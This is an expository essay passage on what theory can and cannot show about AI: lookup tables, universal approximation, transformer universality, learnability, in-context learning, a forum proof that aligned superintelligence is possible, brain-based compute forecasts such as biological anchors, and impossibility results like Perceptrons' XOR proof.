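Language models make such a table easy to size, because they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Suppose the list has 50,000 tokens and a prompt is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 English words. The number of possible prompts is

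$$50{,}000^{1000}=\left(10^{4.699}\right)^{1000}=10^{4699}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even with one atom per entry, it would run out at prompts of 18 tokens.

Block knew about this problem. He estimated $10^{1500}$ strings for an hour's conversation, and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. This answer works for his purpose because he wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggested ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the test to an 850-word version of English, but admitted that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

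A table that lists a reply to every possible prompt can sometimes be replaced by a much shorter program that gives the same answers. The language model GPT-2 accepted prompts of about 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and its weights took up roughly six gigabytes. It therefore assigned a continuation to more than $10^{4699}$ prompts, though often a poor one. But most tables have no short equivalent. Six gigabytes is 48 billion bits, so there are at most $2^{48{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different programs of that size, while the number of ways to fill the table, even with one-token replies, is 50,000 raised to the power $10^{4699}$. We can't infer from the table's existence whether a good version of it is among the few that a short program can reproduce.

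Aaronson thinks philosophers of AI should care about the resources a program needs, not only whether the program exists. He generously assumes that two people exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of suitable replies is then finite, so some program computes them, and nobody can use computability theory to show that machines must fail the Turing Test. The physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, would need a claim about resources, such as that any program that passes must use time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim, but unlike the claim that no program exists, it isn't trivially false.

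He also passes on a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate the brain, "but maybe not by a program that humans could ever write". The lookup table does not rule out this possibility, so "we can build it" does not follow from "a program exists".

### Universal approximation

Universal approximation theorems are the neural-network counterpart of the table. George Cybenko proved a well-known version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another in the same year. They concern networks with one hidden layer, which compute

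$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\sigma$ is a fixed simple function, and the numbers $a_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are adjustable. For any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, there is a number of units $N$ and a choice of weights for which $g$ stays within that tolerance of $f$ everywhere in the region.

Suppose the function is $x^2$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, and let $r(z)$ be the operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Four units are enough for a decent copy:

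$$g(x)=\tfrac14\,r(x)+\tfrac12\,r(x-\tfrac14)+\tfrac12\,r(x-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12\,r(x-\tfrac34)$$

Up to $x=\tfrac14$ only the first unit is active, and $g$ has slope $\tfrac14$. The second unit then switches on and raises the slope to $\tfrac34$, and the third and fourth raise it to $\tfrac54$ and $\tfrac74$. The graph of $g$ is therefore four straight pieces that meet the curve at their ends and differ from it by at most $\tfrac1{64}$. Doubling the number of units divides the error by four, so a hundred units reduce it to 1 in 40,000.

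This construction was easy because we already had a formula for $x^2$. Nobody has a formula for "shows a tyre", so nobody can calculate the weights of a tyre recogniser this way. The guarantee also holds only inside the region. Outside it, at $x=3$, the four-unit network gives 4.5 instead of 9.

The number of units is a bigger problem. With two inputs, the pieces have to cover a square, and ten divisions along each side make 100 patches. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, so the same ten divisions per input make $10^{1024}$ patches. Functions with helpful structure need far fewer units, and tyre recognition presumably has plenty of it, since real networks can recognise tyres. But the theorem covers structured and unstructured functions alike, so it gives no reason to expect that a small network will be enough in any particular case.

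Neural networks aren't special in this respect either. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired, yet few people have wanted to use polynomials to recognise tyres. The explanation for neural networks' success must therefore be something that polynomials lack.

### Transformers as universal computers

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, reads the text so far, produces one more token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its characteristic operation, attention, lets the calculation at one position draw on earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

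Roughly, each token the network writes records one step of the simulated Turing machine: its internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the network computes the machine's current position on the tape, finds in the earlier tokens the last symbol written there, and applies the machine's rule. Since any computer program can run on a Turing machine, the transformer can in this sense run any program.

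The proof depends on several idealisations:

- The network's internal numbers have unlimited precision. It must distinguish step 1,000,000 from step 1,000,001, and longer runs need more digits. Real models typically store each number in 16 bits or fewer.
- The network may write as many intermediate tokens as it likes before answering.
- Everything it has written stays in view, whereas real models have a maximum text length.
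- Attention can pick out exactly one earlier position, whereas in practice it blends several.

The mathematicians also chose the weights themselves, so no training was involved.

Some of these assumptions are less demanding than they look. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that the number of digits only has to grow with the logarithm of the length of the run, and that about one written token per simulated step is enough. Their work also matters in practice, because a transformer that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of calculation per token, while one that writes out its working can do much more. A real transformer has finite memory and so isn't strictly universal, but the same is true of a laptop.

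Many systems are universal, including some that are impractical for everyday computing. Mathematicians have proved universality for the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, and for the card game Magic: The Gathering. Prolog, a programming language made for hand-written facts and rules, is also universal. A defender of symbolic AI can therefore cite the same kind of theorem as a defender of transformers, and neither gains an advantage.

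### Representable, learnable and learned

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) remarks that because networks can represent so many mechanisms, the question is whether they can learn them from data. A network can represent a task if some setting of the network's weights performs the task, and it can learn the task if training can find such a setting with feasible data and computation. Even if a task is learnable, only examining a particular trained network can show whether that network has learned it.

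Training can fail to find a suitable network even when one exists, as in a puzzle that computer scientists call parity. The puzzle has 50 switches and a light. A secret set of the switches is connected to the light, which is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. The task is to train a network to predict the light from many examples, each giving a random setting of the switches and the state of the light.

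The task is certainly representable. Let $s$ be the number of connected switches that are up. Then the expression

$$s-2\,r(s-1)+2\,r(s-2)-2\,r(s-3)+\dots$$

equals 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even. With $s=3$, for example, it gives $3-4+2=1$. A network with one hidden layer of 50 units can compute this for any secret set, by giving connected switches a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

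Whether the task is learnable depends on the method. Someone who knows that the light follows a parity rule can treat each observation as an equation and solve the equations, which usually takes only a few more than 50 observations. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights, and this method does much worse. Suppose the secret set is switches 1 and 3, and the current guess is switches 1 and 2. The guess is half right, but it predicts the light correctly only when switches 2 and 3 are in the same position, which is half the time. Every wrong set scores exactly 50%, so the score doesn't show which guesses are nearly correct, and there are about $10^{15}$ sets to choose from. Proofs that learning is intractable often start from tasks like this one.

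Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah tried the experiment in 2017. Training took longer as they added switches, and with 30 of them the network did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua studied training data that includes intermediate results. In the switch puzzle, these might be a running record of whether the number of connected switches seen so far is odd or even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one more switch, so the network has a series of easy steps to learn. But whoever writes the record must already know which switches are connected.

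A network that gets every training example right may still not have learned the task. If the correct answer depends on switch 3, but switches 3 and 7 always moved together in the training data, a network that relies on switch 7 would score perfectly until someone moved the two separately.

### Do language models run gradient descent on a prompt?

Researchers ran into the same distinctions when they tried to explain in-context learning. A language model shown a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, will often supply the French, even though its weights don't change. Late in 2022, two groups (Johannes von Oswald et al. and Ekin Akyürek et al.) proposed that the network might be carrying out a learning algorithm internally as it reads the examples.

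Both groups constructed transformers that do this for linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight-line rule to examples. Suppose the prompt has pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ and a new input $x$, and we want a number $w$ such that $y=wx$. Start with $w=0$ and take one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$. This gives $w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for the new input is

$$wx=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)$$

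A simplified attention layer can calculate this. It multiplies the new input $x$ by each example's input $x_i$, uses the product as the weight on that example's answer $y_i$, and adds up the weighted answers. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a step size of 0.1 and a new input of 3, the prediction is $0.1\times(6+24)=3$. The right answer is 6, and two more layers can each take another step, giving 4.5 and then 5.25.

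So transformers can represent gradient descent in context. Both groups also trained small transformers on large numbers of regression problems and found that their predictions closely matched those of standard learning algorithms, which is evidence that networks can learn to implement such algorithms. However, the networks were trained only on regression problems, and the closest matches came from transformers with simplified attention. Even then, the networks may be using a different algorithm. Deqing Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that trained transformers improved from layer to layer faster than gradient descent would, at a rate more like that of a faster procedure related to Newton's method.

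Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion weights, trained on ordinary text. Here, however, the two changed the model's outputs in different ways and differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. The formula above is a sum, so the order of the examples doesn't affect it, but language models often answer differently when the examples in the prompt are shuffled. Gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time does depend on their order, so this doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis.

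Gilad Deutch and colleagues re-examined measurements that seemed to show that learning from a prompt resembles gradient descent in real models. They found that untrained models scored about as high, although untrained models can't learn from a prompt. The resemblance improved when they adjusted gradient descent so that each layer used only the information available to it at that point. Gradient descent is therefore at best a loose analogy for how language models learn from a prompt. The construction was still useful because it gave the experimenters a precise hypothesis to test.

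### A proof that an aligned superintelligence exists

In September 2024 a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, offered a proof that an aligned superintelligence is possible, without showing how to build one. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at everything, and an aligned one does what people want. The post was a response to claims that an aligned superintelligence might be impossible even in principle.

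1. Call a state of the world reachable if some group of people could in principle bring it about with their hands, voices and so on.
2. There are finitely many reachable states, because a list of instructions of limited length is enough to specify each of them.
3. Given preferences that rank the states, at least one reachable state is the best.
4. Some group of people, acting in the right way, would bring that state about. Their behaviour amounts to a function from what they perceive to what they do, and that function is finite.
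5. A lookup table can represent any finite function, and a lookup table is a program. Some program would therefore produce the same actions as the group.
6. A program that brings about the best reachable outcome is both aligned and superintelligent.

The argument mostly works if we accept its definitions, but readers of the post attacked the definitions. One parodied the argument by supposing that we achieve the best outcome by some method, calling that method a superintelligence, and concluding that a superintelligence can achieve the best outcome. Others said that people's preferences may be too inconsistent to rank the states, or that we want a process that stays safe indefinitely, which a table can't capture, especially if the system can rewrite itself. The author replied cleverly to the last point that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, so it must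 also be better at refraining from rewriting itself. That follows from the definition, but it isn't evidence that any system a company builds will refrain.

Another reader pointed out that a real machine gives off heat and takes time to answer, so it affects the world in ways that the table's entries don't include. The author replied that the proof concerned a mathematical object, which has no physical effects, and that a compact approximation would in any case need less thinking time than human brains. The second reply matters much more to an engineer, but steps 1 to 6 don't support it. The counting argument shows that most tables have no compact approximation, so we would need a separate argument that this one does, such as that human brains are compact and already compute something similar.

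An engineer who had to build the table would need to know the best action in every situation, and if she knew that she wouldn't need the table. She can't find it by trial and error, because she has no way to test whether a table is the right one. She can't pick one at random either. That would work for Shannon's codebooks, because almost all of them were good, but almost every random table of actions is gibberish. One commenter did sketch a constructive version, but its first step was to build a superintelligence that models people and the world extremely accurately.

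If we rank the states from worst to best, the same six steps prove that there is a program that brings about the worst outcome any group of people could cause. Both programs exist in the same sense, so the proof gives no reason to think a good outcome is more likely than a terrible one.

Aaronson gives an example from number theory. In 2011 the largest known prime was $2^{43112609}-1$. The phrase "the first prime larger than $2^{43112609}-1$" picks out exactly one number, and a program that tries each candidate in turn is sure to find it, but nobody would call that number a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that we have an efficient procedure for writing out the digits of $2^{43112609}-1$ but none that provably does the same for the next prime. "The program that brings about the best reachable state" is the same sort of description, and it is harder to use, since mathematicians at least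 know how to check whether a number is prime.

The proof lets a builder answer the objection that "aligned superintelligence" is a contradiction in terms, since on these definitions it isn't. I doubt that many pessimists were making that objection, though some may have been. The more common worry is that nobody knows how to build an aligned superintelligence, or how to tell whether they have succeeded, and the proof doesn't address that worry.

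A related essay, *Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI*, assumes more and comes closer to describing how to build such a program. Its premise is that for every person there could be a machine whose outputs nobody could statistically distinguish from that person's, even using $10^{35}$ computer operations. The essay then imagines replacing the world's decision-makers with their copies one at a time, starting with the president of the United States. If any replacement noticeably changed how the world turned out, the rest of the world would have distinguished the copy from the person, contradicting the premise. So a world run entirely by the copies should turn out as it would have under the people.

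The step from one replacement to all of them needs more care. If each replacement could undetectably shift the odds of some outcome by one part in a billion, ten billion replacements could take that outcome from impossible to certain. The premise therefore has to mean that the copies are almost unimaginably good. The author is extremely confident that people can make accurate copies, but gives no method, cost or date, and says that building and validating them may follow a different, more practical path. Even so, this version is more useful to an engineer than the six-step proof, because she could try to copy one person doing one job and compare the copy's decisions with the person's.

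## The human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so whatever it does requires neither a lookup table bigger than the universe nor infinitely precise arithmetic. That makes it more encouraging to an engineer than the proofs about tables and idealised networks, and people who run AI laboratories often cite it. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. The argument runs:

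1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical objects.
3. Some other physical system, of a kind people could build, can do whatever a brain does.
4. So a machine can have general intelligence.

### Doubts about the premises

The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that people have general intelligence. He thinks the human mind is highly specialised and seems general only because we rarely think of the problems it can't handle. A woman who recognises a friend's face at a glance couldn't recognise it from a printed list of 10,000 brightness values. Hassabis agrees that any system with finite time and memory has to specialise to some degree, but says the brain is close enough to a Turing machine that in theory it could learn anything computable.

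The dispute goes away if "general intelligence" just means the range of abilities that people have, which is how Hassabis defines it. But then the argument can't show that a machine far more capable than people is possible, because nobody has ever seen a brain like that. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives separate reasons to think brains leave room for improvement. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can perform billions of steps per second, one after another. He also estimates that the brain uses about half a million times more energy for its computation than thermodynamics requires.

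Some philosophers doubt that the mind is physical. Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, and took this as evidence that reason does not come from matter. Language models have undermined that evidence. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about half leaned towards a physical account of the mind and about a third leaned against one. But much of the modern disagreement is about consciousness. David Chalmers, who thinks that physics alone doesn't explain conscious experience, also thinks that a silicon system organised like a brain would behave like one.

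The claim that another physical system could do what a brain does is trivially true, since human reproduction creates new brains. The argument therefore has to be about a system that people can design, usually a computer. John Searle objected that a computer simulating a brain would no more think than a computer simulating a storm would make anyone wet. This objection matters little for claims about abilities, because simulated arithmetic still gives the right sum, and a simulated engineer could produce a real bridge design.

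A more practical worry is that the computer might have to imitate the brain in more detail than is feasible. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary dialogue, one character suggests that since the brain is our only example, perhaps nothing short of simulating every neurotransmitter would work. Yudkowsky replies that this is conceivable, but that it would be bizarre if evolution had found the most efficient possible design. He takes more seriously the idea that slow chemical changes inside neurons do important work that the usual estimates leave out. Copying a nervous system is difficult. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and in the 2020s they were still trying to build a simulation that behaved like the worm.

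None of these doubts makes human-level machine intelligence look impossible, and the brain also casts doubt on proofs that it would require an infeasible amount of computation. The harder problem is getting from the conclusion that such a machine is possible to building one.

### Birds and the Sun

People used to make the same argument about flight, with birds in place of brains. *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (Scientific American, 1869) called human flight "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" until somebody found a material as light and strong as a goose quill. The astronomer Simon Newcomb similarly agreed in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that a mechanical copy of a bird, no heavier than the original, would fly. But he thought carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

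Newcomb's main argument was about scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of a later article by Newcomb, gives his example of a machine that fits in a matchbox and can carry a button. If the machine weighs 1 gram and the button 2 grams, the wings lift 3 grams in all. At double the size, they lift 12 grams and the machine weighs 8, so it can carry two buttons. At three times the original size, the wings lift 27 grams and the machine weighs 27 grams, so it can carry nothing.

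In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb wrote that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly" (reproduced in Beaty, 1999, *Newcomb's paper*).

Newcomb's sentence was true, since no living bird that can fly weighs nearly as much as a man. His mistake was to treat the scaling law as a barrier. The law assumes that the larger machine has the same speed and proportions, but lift grows with the square of speed, and a builder can change the proportions. Newcomb did consider speed, and pictured a pilot flying at several hundred feet per second with no safe way to land. The Wrights' machine needed only about 45 feet per second. He had also wanted a metal sheet a millimetre thick and as stiff as a board. The Wrights stretched cotton over wooden frames and braced two wings against each other with wires, which gave them 47 square metres of wing on a machine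 weighing about 270 kilograms. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911 without any new metal or force, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's verdict.

Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance, and he and his brother Orville built wings that a pilot could twist in the same way. But he told engineers in Chicago in 1901, in a lecture that HackerNoon has republished, that anyone who wanted to learn to fly had to get into a machine and try it. The brothers also laid the pilot flat instead of upright, which cut the area of his body facing the wind from five square feet to one and saved half a horsepower. The materials for their first glider cost about $15, so they could build another if a wing shape failed. A light petrol engine later supplied the power.

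The Sun is a similar existence proof for fusion energy. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that it shines by fusing hydrogen into helium, and physicists had worked out the reactions by 1939. In 2022 a fusion experiment at an American laboratory released 3.15 megajoules after lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the fuel, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. More than a century after Eddington's suggestion, nobody has built a fusion power station.

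The Sun's method of fusion works because the Sun is so large. Its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap. An ordinary power station needs about three billion watts of heat. Producing that much would take a cube of the Sun's core 220 metres on each side, weighing 1.6 billion tonnes, under a pressure that only a star's gravity can maintain. Engineers therefore use a different fuel, usually at about ten times the temperature of the Sun's core, and hold it with magnets or crush it with lasers. The Sun is not evidence that this can be done cheaply, and each serious attempt costs billions of dollars.

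In these respects the brain is much closer to the bird. It works at body temperature and ordinary pressure, runs on the energy in a few slices of bread a day, and doesn't need to be enormous. Researchers can often test a small version of a new learning program in an afternoon. But nobody knows in any detail how a brain learns, whereas anyone can see the shape of a wing. And the largest AI experiments, like those in fusion, are now very expensive.

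### How much computation a brain does

An engineering claim based on the brain needs at least an estimate of the computing resources required and a way to search for the right program. Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates the resources mainly by counting signals. A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ connections between neurons, and each connection carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, for a total of $10^{13}$ to $2\times10^{15}$ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes roughly $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second.

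Physics puts a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough for a machine to match the brain, and put the chance that it would need more than $10^{21}$ below 10%. He warned that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists don't agree on the subject.

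These figures apply only if somebody already has the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about $10^{14}$ operations a second, so ten of them, for $100,000, would have matched his central estimate. But the buyer would not have known what software to run on them.

Brains acquire much of their software by learning, so we can also count the computation in an upbringing. Thirty years is about $9.5\times10^8$ seconds:

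$$10^{15}\ \text{operations per second}\times 9.5\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}\approx 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

Google's language model PaLM took about $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations to train in 2022, two and a half times the estimate of $10^{24}$ for a human brain's first thirty years. As of September 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was for xAI's Grok 4, at about $5\times10^{26}$ operations according to the research institute Epoch AI, or 500 times the estimate for the brain. PaLM was less capable than a thirty-year-old, so training a model with $10^{24}$ operations clearly doesn't guarantee a human-level mind.

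People learn from far less data than language models do. Someone who read four words a second for sixteen hours a day would get through about 2.5 billion words in thirty years. Meta trained a 2024 language model on about 15 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much text. At a conference in New Delhi, Hassabis said that the brain "doesn't need the entire internet to learn", as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. The brain therefore proves that it is possible to learn from much less data, but engineers haven't found out how to do it.

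Another reason is that evolution had been shaping the structure of a newborn's brain for hundreds of millions of years, so the 30-year figure leaves out most of the search.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, tried to turn this kind of calculation into a forecast in Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using several quantities related to the brain, and then estimated when somebody could afford that many. Epoch AI gives her typical figures and the weight she put on each:

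| Anchor | What it is based on | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing up to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of up to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples of up to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples of up to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
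| Genome | A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. Her lifetime figure is 10,000 times higher than the one calculated above, partly because things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

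The evolution figure assumes that about $10^{21}$ creatures with neurons were alive at any time, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a tiny worm's. At $10^4$ operations a second each, they would have performed about $10^{41}$ operations over roughly a billion years. Evolution is the one search method known to have produced a human brain, but repeating it with that many operations would take as much compute as 200 trillion training runs the size of Grok 4's.

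For the three anchors in between, the calculation is

$$\text{training operations}=F\times H\times N$$

where $F$ is the number of operations the model performs for each second of experience, $H$ is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, and $N$ is the number of such examples. Cotra set $F$ at about $10^{16}$. If an example lasts 30 seconds and training takes $3\times10^{14}$ examples, the total is about $10^{32}$. If an example lasts a year, as it might for learning to run a company, the same formula gives about $10^{38}$. She called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

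She combined this with trends in prices, spending and the efficiency of training methods, and estimated a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with an 8% chance before 2030.

Yudkowsky agrees that the problem is "solvable in principle because human brains solve it", and that somebody will therefore probably solve it eventually. But he argues that we can learn almost nothing from the brain about when that will happen. He thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first can be graphed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated in 1988 that the brain does $10^{13}$ operations a second, and predicted that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

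Yudkowsky compares using the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs to reasoning that a brain uses 20 watts, so AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The energy argument is obviously absurd because we know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice because we don't understand either. He also argued that such estimates would tend to be too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation.

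Scott Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, and right that progress would come mainly from training larger models. But useful computation, adjusted for better methods, had grown 10.7 times a year, not the 3.6 times her model implied. Over five years, that is a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600. Her biggest error was in estimating how much training methods would improve. She had based that estimate largely on one study of image recognition, and said at the time that she had looked into this part of the model least.

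Cotra's table assumes 2020 methods, but methods improved about threefold a year, or about 240-fold by 2025. Grok 4's training run used $5\times10^{26}$ operations, equivalent to about $10^{29}$ operations with 2020 methods. That exceeds her lifetime anchor and is about a thousandth of her short-horizon anchor. If useful computation keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach her medium-horizon figure in late 2030. Alexander reports that a similar recalculation of a later version of her model also gives 2030.

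Recent models are about as capable as she would have expected along the way. In 2020 she wrote that models trained on short examples could probably do a lot of valuable work, such as customer service and routine programming. Alexander writes that by early 2026 the best systems were handling tasks that take a person hours and were close to handling tasks that take a full day. A Google model had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

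Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late, and the largest error came from progress in knowledge, which he had said nobody knew how to graph. But he had expected that if AGI took until 2040, researchers would reach it by a very different route, and as of February 2026 Alexander saw no such change. Growth in knowledge also turned out to be quite steady once people measured it. The brain had little to do with the error. Alexander finds that the forecast barely changes if we drop the evolution anchor and the other odd ones. We still don't know whether a machine needs anything like $3\times10^{34}$ operations, so a forecast that uses the number may turn out right even if the number is irrelevant.

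### The brain does not pick a method

People who write rules by hand, train neural networks or want to scan and simulate a brain can all cite the human brain in support of their work. It gives each approach the same weak support, because it shows only that some arrangement of matter has the abilities in question. Birds similarly showed that flight was possible, but aeroplanes fly with fixed wings and propellers or jets rather than by flapping. A flapping aircraft powered by its pilot's legs stayed up for about 20 seconds in 2010, more than a century after the Wright brothers' first flight.

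The brain would support hand-written rules more directly if it were a system of rules. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for something close to this in 1988. They noted that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and the mind applies rules to those parts wherever they occur. A network that only associates inputs with outputs might learn the first thought without the second. They concluded that if the brain's neurons work like such networks, the networks must be running a system of symbols and rules that underlies our thinking, much as transistors run a word processor.

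Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, replied that a system can behave as if it followed rules without containing any. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to produce the past tense of English verbs from examples. They did not give it the rule "add -ed", yet it applied the ending to many verbs it had never seen, and at one stage it made errors like those of children. It also gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", an error its critics cited. The dispute continues, but the evidence from networks has improved. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a suitably trained network could combine newly learned words in new ways about as well as people could, and made similar mistakes.

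Even if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, people might still be unable to write the rules down. English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", but few of them could state the rule about the order of adjectives, and linguists still argue over it. Any rules in the brain came from evolution and experience, and nobody has extracted them. In a book published in 2000, Fodor himself doubted that rules operating on the parts of thoughts could explain how people judge which of the many things they know are relevant to a problem.

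The brain is weak evidence for neural networks, and the case for them now rests on what trained networks can do. Their designers borrowed the idea of many simple connected units from the brain, but a language model learns by gradient descent on trillions of words, and there is little evidence that brains learn that way.

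## Arguments that a capability is impossible in principle

People also use theory to argue that AI will never have some ability. A sound argument of this kind is very useful to an engineer because it applies to every team, method and budget. The standard example is Turing's halting proof, and an engineer who knows it can safely turn down a contract to build a code reviewer that is right about every program. But an impossibility proof applies only to the exact task it covers. Turing's proof doesn't rule out a reviewer that is right about most programs, and programmers use such tools. The best-known impossibility arguments about language models are mostly informal, so it is hard to tell what they would rule out even if they were right.

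### Five kinds of impossibility

In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy sorts these arguments by the kind of obstacle claimed. The disputed ability is human-level language. One possible test is whether people, including experts, can tell a model's side of any conversation from a person's.

| Obstacle | The claim | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Not computable | No program can produce human-level language | Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can do something no computer can |
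| Intractable | Some program could, but it would need infeasible time or memory | Fodor's doubts about how people judge which of their beliefs are relevant |
| Not learnable | A practical program exists, but a language model cannot learn to do the same from feasible amounts of data | LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of how the world works |
| Not representable | No setting of a language model's weights would do it | The comparison of language models with programs that only count which words follow which |
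| Not computation at all | Producing human-level language is not a computational process | The claim that a model trained only on text cannot, even in principle, learn what words mean |

A claim that no program can do something needs a proof, unless it is offered only as a conjecture. Guerzhoy reads Fodor's argument as a conjecture, because Fodor didn't claim that people always solve the problem exactly either.

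Many arguments that a capability is impossible in principle are actually about whether a model will learn it. Critics often say that language models lack some mechanism, such as a way to reason about the effects of interventions. A large enough network could represent almost any such mechanism, so the question is whether training will produce it. The answer depends on data, computing power and training methods, and can change from one model to the next.

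In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that the language model GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the task was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could add two-digit numbers. Guerzhoy suspects that the prediction came from thinking of language models as word counters. A program that picks each word based only on the previous four can't add two twenty-digit numbers written out digit by digit, because it has no access to most of the digits, whereas a transformer can draw on the whole text.

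Noam Chomsky and two colleagues made a similar prediction in 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone. Current models read the sentence correctly.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) contains the most famous impossibility proofs about neural networks. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. Consider the parity puzzle with only two switches, both connected, so that the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". If an input is 1 when its switch is up and 0 when it is down, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ have to satisfy four conditions:

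$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

The four conditions correspond to both switches down, only the first up, only the second up, and both up. Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1+w_2>\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

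Adding one layer removes the obstacle, because the formula given earlier for 50 switches works here with two hidden units. Researchers knew in 1969 that larger networks could do this, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of simple threshold units can compute any logical function.

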